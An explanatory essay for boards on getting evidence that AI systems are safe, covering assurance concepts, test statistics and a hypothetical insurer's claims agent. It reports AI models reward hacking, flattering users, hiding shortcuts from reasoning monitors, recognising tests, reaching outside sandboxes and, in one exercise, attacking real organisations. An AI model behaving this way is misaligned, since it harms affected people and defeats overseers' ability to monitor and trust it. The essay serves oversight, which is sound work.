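# How boards and executives can get evidence that AI systems are safe, beyond performance metrics

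## What boards need to know about AI systems, and what assurance means

AI assurance means checking the rules and controls around an artificial intelligence (AI) system and giving the people accountable for that system a conclusion they can rely on. Much of its vocabulary comes from accounting and internal auditing, where company directors have long depended on other people's checks. Directors depend on such checks more than usual with AI, because they are accountable for systems they do not operate and mostly do not know how to inspect.

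Directors serve part-time, meet periodically and rely heavily on information from management, as Jørgensen (2026) points out in *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance*. These limits on oversight predate AI, which adds a gap in knowledge. In PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026), 71% of about 600 directors of US public companies said their board needed stronger AI skills. *Governance of AI* (Marks, Abrash and Probst, 2025) reports that 66% of respondents to a Deloitte survey said their boards had "limited to no knowledge or experience" of AI, down from 79% in the previous survey. These findings should be read with some caution because PwC and Deloitte both sell advice to boards, though directors have little motive to criticize their own board.

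*AI agents are testing corporate governance* (Gibson, 2026) describes an IBM survey of more than 3,200 senior executives in eight countries across Europe and the Middle East. Eight in ten said an AI-related incident had come before their board or top executives in the past year, but only 40% of those organisations cited a change to their AI policy in response. IBM sells software for governing AI, so it has a commercial interest in the findings. Its definition of "incident" covers anything from a data exposure to a bad automated decision, so the figure shows how often boards and top executives hear of AI problems, but very little about how serious they are.

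### Who does what

Companies separate the people who run a system from the people who check it. The board of directors decides how much risk the company will accept, hands the running of the business to executives and holds them to account. Executives own the company's controls. The *Glossary Comparison* (2024) from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, defines a control as any action that management, the board or others take to manage risk and make the organisation more likely to meet its objectives. For an AI system, a control might be a payment cap, an approval step or a monitor that raises an alarm. The executive who owns a control is accountable for whether it works.

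Risk and compliance staff set rules for the operating departments, advise them on those rules and challenge people who bend them. But they are still part of management, and the IIA describes their role as "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines. Internal audit is the company's own checking function. It reports to the board and does not run anything it checks. External auditors are brought in because a law or regulator requires them, or because the board or management has asked for a further opinion. The IIA calls this division the three lines model. A July 2026 version, included in the IIA's *Statements of Position*, replaced the earlier paper. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) reports that the core structure survived.

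PwC's *Board oversight of AI transformation* (2026) recommends the same split. Management works out when a person must approve, review or override what an AI system does, and the board makes sure that management has done so.

In the survey that Gibson describes, 98% of executives said that their organisation had formally assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level. But they disagreed about who is accountable when an AI agent causes harm, and only 17% chose the most common answer, the chief information or technology officer. In IBM's (2026) survey of 2,000 technology executives worldwide, two-thirds of the chief information and technology officers said that they were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control. An organisation can therefore name an owner for every risk without giving that person the means to manage it.

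### Models and agents

A model is the part of an AI system that turns an input, such as a question or a photograph, into an output. In a conventional claims program, a programmer writes a line of code that holds back any payment above a certain sum, and an auditor who can read code can find that line. Developers of a modern AI model instead start with billions of numbers, which a training program adjusts a little at a time until the outputs score well on the examples and tasks the developers chose. The code that runs the trained model is mostly arithmetic on those numbers, and no line of it sets how the model will treat a doubtful invoice, because that depends on all the numbers together. Researchers can trace some of what happens inside a model, but nobody can yet translate the numbers into a complete list of rules.

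An AI agent is a model that can take actions. PwC describes it as a system that receives a high-level objective, works through the task with tools such as databases, search or other software, and adjusts its actions to the results until it has finished. Companies usually direct an agent with instructions in ordinary language, such as "do not pay more than this without approval". Any director can understand that instruction, but it is only another input to the model and does not guarantee that the agent will comply. Someone has to observe what the agent does, or enforce the limit through the software around it.

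### What assurance is

The IIA defines assurance as a "statement intended to increase the level of stakeholders' confidence" in an organisation's governance, risk management and control processes, "when compared to established criteria". Stakeholders are anyone with an interest in the organisation, including its board, customers and regulators. Criteria describe how things should be and are agreed beforehand.

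The definition does not mention evidence, so on its own it would fit a confident letter from the chief executive that cites the company's own policy. The IIA addresses this in a neighbouring entry, where it ties assurance services to "objective assessments". In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) define assurance as evidence-backed statements that those processes are effective. A board needs this stricter definition. Assurance is a statement, backed by evidence, that an organisation's rules, risk management and controls work, made so that someone else can rely on it.

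A passenger lift illustrates how assurance differs from testing, evidence, compliance, trust and advice. An engineer who loads the car with weights to see whether the brakes hold is testing, and the recorded results are evidence. If the lift meets the building regulations, its owner is in compliance, which the IIA defines as adherence to laws, contracts, policies and other requirements. A lift can comply even if nobody has checked it, and the regulations may overlook a dangerous fault. Passengers who step in without a thought show trust, but they would do the same if the brakes were worn. A competent inspector with no stake in the answer provides assurance by weighing the results and signing a statement that the brakes and the maintenance routine meet the standard. The owner and the tenants can act on that statement without checking the lift themselves. If the inspector also recommends a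 better make of brake, that is advice, which the IIA treats as a separate service.

AI auditors have much less to inspect against than lift inspectors, who work from a detailed standard. Gomez and colleagues describe standards and evaluation methods for the most capable AI systems as still "nascent". Often the company being audited sets the standard itself. A finding that it follows its own AI policy gives little assurance if the policy is weak, so a director should ask to see the policy along with the finding.

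There is also some disagreement over how assurance relates to audit. Internal auditors generally treat an audit as the work and assurance as the conclusion it produces. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, an audit examines a system's outcomes, mostly after its release, and looks for failures to comply. Assurance also examines how people designed, built and now run the system, and it continues throughout the system's life with the aim of improving it.

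Whichever usage a company adopts, a statement about process is only indirect evidence of how a system behaves. Kim and colleagues assume that good process leads to good behaviour, and they acknowledge that demonstrating this rigorously would take long studies in many fields. They have tried their method on two systems, a document-tagging tool at a large private firm and a tool that a public agency uses to allocate housing assistance. Their assumption is reasonable, but a board also needs evidence about the system's behaviour itself.

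### Performance metrics and safety properties

Boards see many performance metrics, which measure how well a system does its task, such as its accuracy, its speed, its score on a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) or the money it saves. PwC warns directors against relying on counts of users, sessions or tokens (the fragments of text that suppliers use to meter and bill use of a model), because heavy use may reflect experiment or even misuse. It recommends pairing these counts with measures of outcome, such as progress against strategic goals. That is sound advice for judging whether AI is worth the money, but such progress is still a measure of performance, and a system can do very well on it while breaking a rule.

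A safety property is a statement about what a system must never do, or may do only under stated conditions. It must hold in every case, not just on average. For example, "the lift never moves with its doors open" is a safety property, and a single trip with the doors open makes it false, however many other trips go well. A lift's average waiting time is a performance metric, because short waits can offset long ones.

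### Developers and deployers

A board's access to evidence depends on what its company does. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general AI models, and their boards can have the models themselves examined. Company staff hold the training records, can test a model before release and can compare one version with the next. Gomez and colleagues list what an internal auditor at such a company might see, including evaluation results, logs, monitoring systems and source code. Frontier developers also bring in outside specialists. METR, a research organisation, tests models for dangerous capabilities, Apollo Research tests for scheming and deception, and Irregular tests for skill at cyberattack.

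Access of this kind still leaves large gaps. Gomez and colleagues reported in December 2025 that outside checks dealt with particular technical claims. They found little evidence of assurance over company-wide governance, organisational controls or whether a developer follows its own safety framework (the published policy that ties dangerous abilities to safeguards). The checks also largely left out developers' use of their own models before release. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which many frontier developers have signed, encourages wider coverage. Signatories must assign responsibility for assessing how they manage the gravest risks and must report the results to the board or its equivalent.

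A deployer is a company that uses an AI system in its business, usually one that somebody else built. Its board has less direct access to the model than the developer's board does. The company sends inputs to a supplier's service and receives outputs, along with whatever certificates, test summaries and contract terms the supplier provides. It can run its own tests, but it cannot inspect the training or verify most of what the supplier reports about it. A deployer that downloads a model with publicly available weights, the numbers set during training, can control which version it runs but is no better able to read rules from those numbers.

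Few deployers require independent checks of their suppliers' AI. In the IBM survey that Gibson describes, 54% of executives acknowledged gaps or limitations in how their governance covered AI from vendors and partners. Only 21% monitored third-party AI risk continuously, and 13% required independent assurance or certification. At most of these organisations, what the board believes about a supplier's model therefore depends on what the supplier says and on the company's own checks. The board also cannot count on the supplier to bear the cost of a failure. When an AI system causes significant harm, 14% of the executives thought the vendor should be liable, and 20% favoured sharing liability between vendor and deployer.

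The deployer controls what surrounds the model: the payment software, the approval steps, the staff who review cases, and the records they all produce. Its board can get first-hand evidence from these without the supplier's help.

### An insurer's claims agent

In this hypothetical example, in which all figures are invented, an insurer deploys an AI agent built on a supplier's model to handle 400,000 home insurance claims a year. The agent reads the claim form, photographs and repair estimate, compares them with the policy and issues the payment. Its decisions agree with those of human claims adjusters 97% of the time. The insurer has set one firm limit, which is that the agent may not pay more than $5,000 without a person's approval. About 32,000 claims a year (8%) exceed that sum, or nearly 90 a day.

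The 97% is a performance metric. The rule that a person must approve every payment above $5,000 is a safety property, and the metric doesn't measure whether the agent follows it. The agent could pay the same sum an adjuster would have chosen on all 32,000 large claims and still break the rule each time by paying without approval.

A director who knows only the 97% figure therefore still has three questions to ask management. First, what are the rules? Does the $5,000 limit apply to each payment or to the whole claim, and what counts as a person's approval? Second, does something block payments that break the rules, or does the insurer depend on the agent to follow a written instruction? Third, is the running system the one that was approved, or have the supplier or the insurer's staff changed it since the tests?

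## What performance metrics leave out

An agent whose decisions match the adjusters' 97% of the time may still be breaking the insurer's rules. A good score is poor evidence of safety for four reasons, any one of which is enough. Performance metrics average over cases, so they can hide single breaches. They usually count errors without weighing how serious each one is. They describe expected use and leave out misuse. They also become less informative once people or training programs are rewarded for improving them. There is a serious objection to each reason, and the objections help show which figures are still useful.

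### Averages and single breaches

Suppose the insurer tries out two claims agents (the figures are again invented). Both agree with human adjusters on 97% of 400,000 claims a year, so a board that sees only that percentage cannot tell them apart. Each agent disagrees with adjusters on the other 12,000 claims. The first agent's disagreements are all routine, such as paying $1,900 for a carpet where an adjuster would have paid $1,700, or refusing a claim that an adjuster would have accepted. It sends every payment above $5,000 to a person first. The second agent's disagreements are mostly of the same kind, but 200 of them are payments above $5,000 that an adjuster would have cut or refused and that no person approved.

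Those 200 payments are 0.05% of all claims. If the insurer's engineers eliminated them all, the second agent's score would rise from 97% to 97.05%, and a report in whole numbers would show no change. The engineers could raise accuracy just as much by correcting the agent's handling of 200 carpet claims, but that would not make it any more likely to follow the approval rule.

The insurer should also count the breaches, by matching each payment above $5,000 against its approval records and reporting how many have no approval attached. This count is a metric too, but it is useful only because somebody first wrote down the rule and decided how many breaches were acceptable. Work on the accuracy figure would not have produced the rule or the limit. A count of zero covers only the payments and the period that someone checked, and how much it proves is partly a question of statistics.

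A board that insisted on perfection would never deploy anything, and some engineers would object to any rule that must hold in every case, because they design lifts and aircraft to a tolerated rate of failure. But when there is a tolerated failure rate for a named breach, someone has chosen it and can defend it. Nobody at the insurer decided to tolerate 200 unapproved payments, which the board accepted unknowingly when it accepted the 97%.

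### Errors of unequal size

An accuracy score gives every error the same weight. Overpaying $200 for a carpet and paying $80,000 to a fraudster each count as one of the 12,000 disagreements.

Statisticians can correct a metric that counts all errors equally by weighting each error by the loss it causes. Insurers could do this fairly well for claims because they already price losses. The method works less well where people do not agree on a price for the harm, as with a death or a leaked medical file. It also leaves out disasters that have not yet happened, however likely they have become, because it averages only past losses.

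On 23 March 2005, operators restarting a unit at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped and formed a vapour cloud, which exploded, killing 15 people and injuring more than 170. On the advice of the US Chemical Safety Board, BP set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine safety management and culture at its five US refineries. In its January 2007 report, the panel distinguished personal safety, which concerns falls, cuts and vehicle accidents, from process safety, which means keeping dangerous materials inside the equipment. BP had concentrated on personal safety, and its injury rates had improved. The panel found that BP had mistaken this improvement for a sign that its process safety was acceptable too.

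This case is more troubling than one about output or profit because the injury rate was a safety measure, but for a different hazard. Handrails and driving rules prevent injuries, but they do nothing about a faulty level gauge on a tower. The panel recommended that BP use a set of process safety indicators, both lagging (leaks and fires that have already happened) and leading (signs that the defences are weakening, such as overdue inspections). It also recommended that an independent monitor report to BP's board every year for at least five years.

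The comparison with AI is limited because refinery engineers already understood how a tower overflows, so they knew roughly what to measure once they focused on process safety. AI developers have a shorter history of accidents to learn from, and no history at all for some of the harms they fear most.

### Expected use and misuse

People usually build test sets from the work they expect the system to do, but results can change a great deal when users behave differently. EconoTimes' *Misleading Advice Drives 46.7% Relative Decline in Gemini 3.1 Pro Test Score* (2026) describes how Google DeepMind researchers tested one of Google's models on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for AI agents, and added plausible but wrong advice from the user. The model's pass rate fell from 67.4% to 36.0%. Warning it to watch for bad suggestions recovered only part of the loss.

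The simulated users in that experiment were only mistaken. An insurer's agent will deal with many mistaken claimants, but also with fraudsters trying to make it fail.

The 36.0% is itself a metric, and companies often employ "red teams" to attack their own systems and report how often the attacks succeed. These figures are much better evidence about misuse than accuracy is, but they average over the attacks that the testers thought of, and a real attacker can keep trying. If 1% of attempts to talk the claims agent past its limit succeeded, and attempts were independent, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A fraudster who found a wording that works would use it again and might sell it, which would make the insurer's odds worse. A board that hears "the agent resisted 99% of attacks" also needs to know how many attempts one person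 can make before somebody notices.

### Measures that become targets

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed, in a discussion of monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once officials use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For example, when a call centre rewards staff for short calls, they may start hanging up on customers.

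The problem is acute for AI because developers train models by rewarding them. In reinforcement learning, a training program scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. If flattery or cheating raises the score, training will strengthen that behavior. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model gets a high score in a way its developers did not intend.

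OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes such a failure. In April 2025 the company prepared an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. Among other changes, the update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before release, OpenAI tested the model on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and ran safety tests aimed mostly at malicious users. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and looking at their ratings and how they used it. Results on the fixed tests generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and released the update.

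OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that the model was flattering people, endorsing their doubts, encouraging their anger and urging them to act impulsively. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

OpenAI's early assessment, published without scores, was that several changes that had each looked beneficial separately had together weakened the main reward that kept sycophancy in check, and that user ratings had probably made the problem worse. How much the ratings contributed is uncertain, but user approval had entered the process twice, first as part of the training reward and then as a reason to launch. People often like agreeable answers, so a model trained partly on their approval was likely to do well in a test of their approval. The expert testers' unease was less rigorous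 evidence, but their reactions had not been part of the new reward. OpenAI now says it will block a launch over such concerns even when the A/B results look good.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers check it, themselves or with software, for signs of trouble. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to this written reasoning. Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), gives the details, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the passage. Language about hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, so anyone using it to measure cheating would have reported a great improvement. But features of the model's solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts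 that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If those features are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, the model was taking about four times as many unmentioned shortcuts at the end of the run as at the beginning (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2).

This was one small run, and no production model came out of it. But in a similar Google run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant. The penalty therefore probably caused the silence about hacking.

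Boards know about Goodhart's law from sales targets and bonuses, but they still set targets because a company cannot run without them. The sensible response is to keep some measures separate from rewards. Google cites the incident to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, since the reasoning is useful for monitoring only while training does not reward the model for disguising it. A director can ask whether anyone trained the system on a figure in a board paper or earns a bonus from it. If so, the board needs a second measure that nobody is trying to raise.

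### Safety benchmarks and real work

A board that asked for safety benchmark scores instead of performance metrics in 2024 would often have received another measure of general ability. *Safetywashing* (2024), by Ren and colleagues, compared scores on safety benchmarks with general knowledge and reasoning across dozens of models. Many of the safety scores correlated strongly with general ability and with the amount of computing used in training. A developer could therefore build a bigger model and present its higher safety score as progress on safety, which is the practice the title describes. Ren and colleagues wanted the field to adopt safety measures that are distinct from general ability.

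A safety benchmark can still be sound if its scores correlate with general ability. A model that knows more may tell its users fewer falsehoods, and they benefit whatever the reason. But such a score adds little to what the board already knew from the ability figures, and it does not show whether the developer's safety work had any effect. The models in the study and many of the benchmarks are now old, so its results do not settle whether a test in use today has the same problem. A director can still easily apply its method by asking whether the safety score has gone up with every more capable model, regardless of what the developer did about safety.

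Benchmarks can be a weak guide even to performance. The research group Epoch AI has argued for testing models on tasks people regularly do at work, and repeating the tests to track progress, partly because benchmarks all seem to be running into the same bottlenecks.

An insurer could test models on a sample of past claims and have its own adjusters mark the results. It should learn more about which model suits its work from this trial than from a published index. But the trial still measures only performance, and a model could score very well while ignoring the payment limit.

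### What ability figures are good for

Ability figures are still useful to a board that cares about safety. Ability limits how much harm a system can do, so a system needs more checking as its scores rise. A model that cannot write working code is little threat to anyone's network, but one that can find unknown flaws in software might be a serious threat. Frontier developers build their safety frameworks on this principle. It applies to deployers too, because a company will give a good claims agent more claims and a higher limit than a mediocre one.

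Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, took the idea much further. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers use a single measure, perplexity, to compare models and inform shared safety standards. It comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment, and the researchers record the probability *p* that it gave to the fragment that actually came next. Over *N* fragments,

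loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*, and perplexity = e^loss.

A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments. Lower perplexity is better. OpenAI measures it on internal code that it keeps out of training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 at GPT-3.5, and its models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. With natural logarithms, as in the formula, this means perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

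Under the proposal, developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. A perplexity figure would determine when a developer had to show that its oversight was good enough, but it would not be offered as proof that the model was safe.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan welcomed the data, published Anthropic's own curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit, which a Japanese news report summarises (oaoage, *Anthropic の研究*, 2026). Loss does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Developers can shift the number by changing how they train the model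 or format the test. A limit would also push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous route.

Kaplan supported the first point with OpenAI's published losses and Anthropic's own index of capability:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Anthropic's capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
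| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss but differ widely in capability. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but ranks third on the index. Much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 came from reinforcement learning (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*).

The index is Anthropic's own, and Anthropic competes with OpenAI, but other evidence supports the same conclusion. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A board that followed only perplexity would have seen a nearly flat line through years of large gains. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied reasoning models with publicly available weights. Among models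 of equal perplexity, capability still rose 52% as fast as at the frontier of such models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If that carried over to the leading developers, which Ivanov is not sure it would, a cap on perplexity could at most roughly halve the pace of progress.

Pachocki had already acknowledged some of these problems, including that the metric misses later training and that companies are hard to compare because each measures loss on its own code. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an example of how a developer could cheat. A very capable model that gave the letter Z no probability would have infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z, so the metric would rate it as extremely weak. Auditors would easily catch that trick, but Larsen and colleagues expect subtler ones, and in some cases real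 doubt about what counts as cheating. They would still welcome a cap if a reasonable third party ruled on it, because people can improve an imperfect standard.

Kaplan would rather combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and the degree to which AI is speeding up AI research. The ability to evade monitoring bears more directly on safety than perplexity does, but measuring it still doesn't show what the controls around a model would stop. The two companies also differ over who should do the measuring. The Rupture Brief reports that OpenAI's essays name no outside verifier, while Kaplan's post raises the possibility of placing independent evaluators inside the companies. Goodhart's law supports using independent evaluators, since a developer that must pause at a certain score has a strong reason to report a different one.

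## How much a clean test record proves

Suppose the insurer's board asks for safety tests instead of an accuracy score. Management reports that the claims agent handled 3,000 test claims and never paid more than $5,000 without approval. This result is far more relevant to the approval rule than the 97% accuracy score was, but it rules out less than most people would guess, and a director can work out how much with a calculator.

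### The zero-failure bound

Assume that the agent has a fixed probability *p* of breaking the rule on any one claim, and that the result of one test has no bearing on the next. The chance that a single test comes out clean is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* tests in a row do so is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A high breach rate would make a long clean run very unlikely. By convention, statisticians reject any rate at which a clean run would turn up less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives is the 95% upper limit:

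(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. The shortcut is accurate enough for any run longer than a few dozen tests.

After 3,000 clean tests, the agent's breach rate could still be as high as 0.1%, the upper limit at 95% confidence. That would mean 400 breaches in a year of 400,000 claims. The actual rate may be lower, and the agent may never break the rule.

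| Clean tests in a row | 95% upper limit on the breach rate | Breaches this would allow in 400,000 claims |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | about 11,800 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 400 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 40 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | 4 |

Cutting the limit tenfold takes ten times as many tests. The last row requires 300,000 tests, which is as many claims as the insurer handles in nine months.

The choice of test claims matters as much as their number. Only 8% of claims exceed $5,000, so 3,000 claims drawn at random would include about 240 that test the approval rule. If the insurer ran 3,000 large claims instead, the 0.1% limit would apply to the 32,000 large claims it receives each year. If breaches happen only on large claims, the number of yearly breaches it could not rule out would fall from 400 to 32.

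The number of test rounds before the clean one also matters. If one of the 3,000 tests had failed, the limit would have been about 0.16%, or some 630 breaches a year. Engineers usually fix the fault and run the same tests again. The second run will probably be clean, but it mostly shows that they fixed the fault they had already found. They need new test claims to learn about other faults. Auditors calculate such limits the same way when they check a sample of a company's approvals.

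### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago. Airliner designers aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flying hours. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no practical amount of testing could demonstrate such a low rate. By the formula above, demonstrating it would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years with 1,000 copies of the system running day and night.

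Butler and Finelli also considered a popular workaround, in which separate teams write versions of the same program and the versions vote. Voting gives a very low failure rate only if the versions fail independently, and Butler and Finelli concluded that no experiment could establish this at such low rates. A company that uses a second AI model to check the first has a similar problem, because two models trained on much the same text may make the same mistakes.

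According to Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), an observer who starts with no view about a system's failure rate should, after it has run for some period without failing, give it about an even chance of getting through another period of the same length. So 3,000 clean tests would give the claims agent about an even chance of handling the next 3,000 claims without a breach, and the insurer receives that many in under three days. Engineers usually know more than this about a system they built, but Littlewood and Strigini concluded that anyone who claims extreme reliability after a modest amount of testing must have believed in it almost as strongly before the tests, for other reasons.

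*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by the death rate). A fleet of 100 cars travelling around the clock at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the cars' actual death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

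A company can still establish at little cost that a system breaks a rule less than once in 1,000 cases, which is good enough for many rules, but testing alone cannot establish that a disaster will happen less than once in a billion. The board therefore has to decide what rate it would accept before it can judge whether 3,000 tests are enough.

### Where the assumptions fail for AI

The formula works only if the tests are independent, the test cases resemble real ones, the system stays the same and somebody reliably notices failures. All four conditions are harder to meet with AI.

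Test writers often produce thousands of cases from a few templates by changing the names, dates and sums. If the insurer's 3,000 claims came from 50 templates, and the agent treated every claim from a template alike, the insurer would really have run only 50 tests, and the upper limit would be about 6%. Errors also cluster in use, because the same model handles every claim. A flaw in the model can affect all of them, while a careless adjuster affects only the claims he or she handles.

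The insurance claims used to test an AI system resemble past claims or ones the test writers imagined. Claims after a major flood may resemble neither. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) notes that safeguards are difficult to evaluate under realistic conditions because models and the ways companies use them change so quickly.

The formula assumes claims are drawn at random, but a fraudster chooses which claims to submit. Suppose only one ordinary claim in ten million would trigger some weakness. The agent would have a 97% chance of passing 300,000 random tests, yet a fraudster who found the weakness could exploit it every time. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers with ten tries could get past models' defences about half the time. That figure comes from developers' own results for older models, released between April 2024 and July 2025, and the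 success rate had been falling. Still, a long record of ordinary requests would not have revealed how vulnerable those models were to attack.

The count also starts again whenever the system changes, such as when a supplier updates the model or the insurer's staff rewrite its instructions. After a small change, engineers often carry over some confidence from the old version, which is reasonable for a bridge or a conventional program because they can trace what the change affects. They mostly cannot trace those effects in an AI model, as OpenAI found with its GPT-4o update.

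Finally, a clean record is only as reliable as the review behind it. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the AI-assisted search used to select those transcripts had missed a set that contained a fourth incident. A much wider scan, of about 481 million transcripts, found no others as serious. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses an automated monitor to look for cheating by models under test, and treats the resulting counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

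If a judge catches only half of all breaches, the upper limit doubles, and 3,000 apparently clean tests are consistent with as many as 800 breaches a year. The insurer can judge its payment rule almost perfectly from its approval records. A rule such as "do not mislead the claimant" would be much harder to judge, because even two experienced adjusters might disagree.

### Models that recognise a test

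In 2015 US regulators announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and ran the pollution controls fully only during the test. The cars passed in the laboratory and would have kept passing however many times they were tested there. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust emissions on the road.

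Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but an AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Its training text includes material about AI testing, and test cases often look artificial. A model's recognition that it is probably being tested is called evaluation awareness, and it may change how the model behaves. If a model followed a rule whenever it recognised a test and broke it otherwise, no number of recognised tests would reveal the problem.

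UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on the institute's pre-release tests of models. In one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it might be under evaluation, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

The 96% figure does not show that the model changed its behavior, because a model can consider the possibility that it is in a test and dismiss it, or conclude that it is in a test and behave no differently. The figure also comes from a single test of a pre-release version. To interpret it, a director would need to know how often the same model suspects a test during real work. If that rate is also 96%, the suspicion does not separate tests from real work, and the model has little basis for treating them differently.

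The most pessimistic approach is to throw out every test in which the model had any suspicion. If it was suspicious in 96% of the insurer's 3,000 tests, 120 would remain, and the upper limit would rise from 0.1% to about 2.5%, or nearly 10,000 breaches a year. The right upper limit is probably between these two, but it can't be worked out from the number of tests alone.

A model that suspects it is being tested does not always behave better. UK AISI gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, an exercise in breaking into a simulated network, with internet access on and Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reran the exercise in simulation for the institute, as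 reported in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of a simulation. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Its reasoning about simulation may therefore have been more an excuse for the attacks than their cause.

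Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. Good behaviour in a test the model has recognised deserves less weight, because a reliable model and a merely cautious one would both behave well.

Anthropic's sandbox figures for Mythos 5.2 have to be read with this in mind. A sandbox is a computing environment that restricts what an agent can reach. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers tests in which Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5, another recent model, and 39% for Mythos 5.

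The fall from 39% to 3.1% is far too large to be luck in any test of reasonable size. It is good evidence that the newer model does this much less often than Mythos 5 in situations Anthropic sets up. The gap between 3.1% and 3.3% is almost no evidence of a real difference, because even with 1,000 scenarios, chance would typically move each figure by about half a percentage point.

None of these figures measures the rate in real use. The real rate could be much lower, because most real sandboxes have no deliberate hole in them. It could also be higher, because Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic acknowledges makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. The rate also depends on what counts as a failure. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic test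 that puts something useful just outside a weakened sandbox. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but went on to misbehave far less often than earlier models. A board paper could report either the reaching outside or the later misbehaviour as "the escape rate".

A director doesn't have to settle any of this to see that 3.1% isn't zero, so a company that needs its agent to stay inside the sandbox every time should not rely on the model's own behavior to keep it there.

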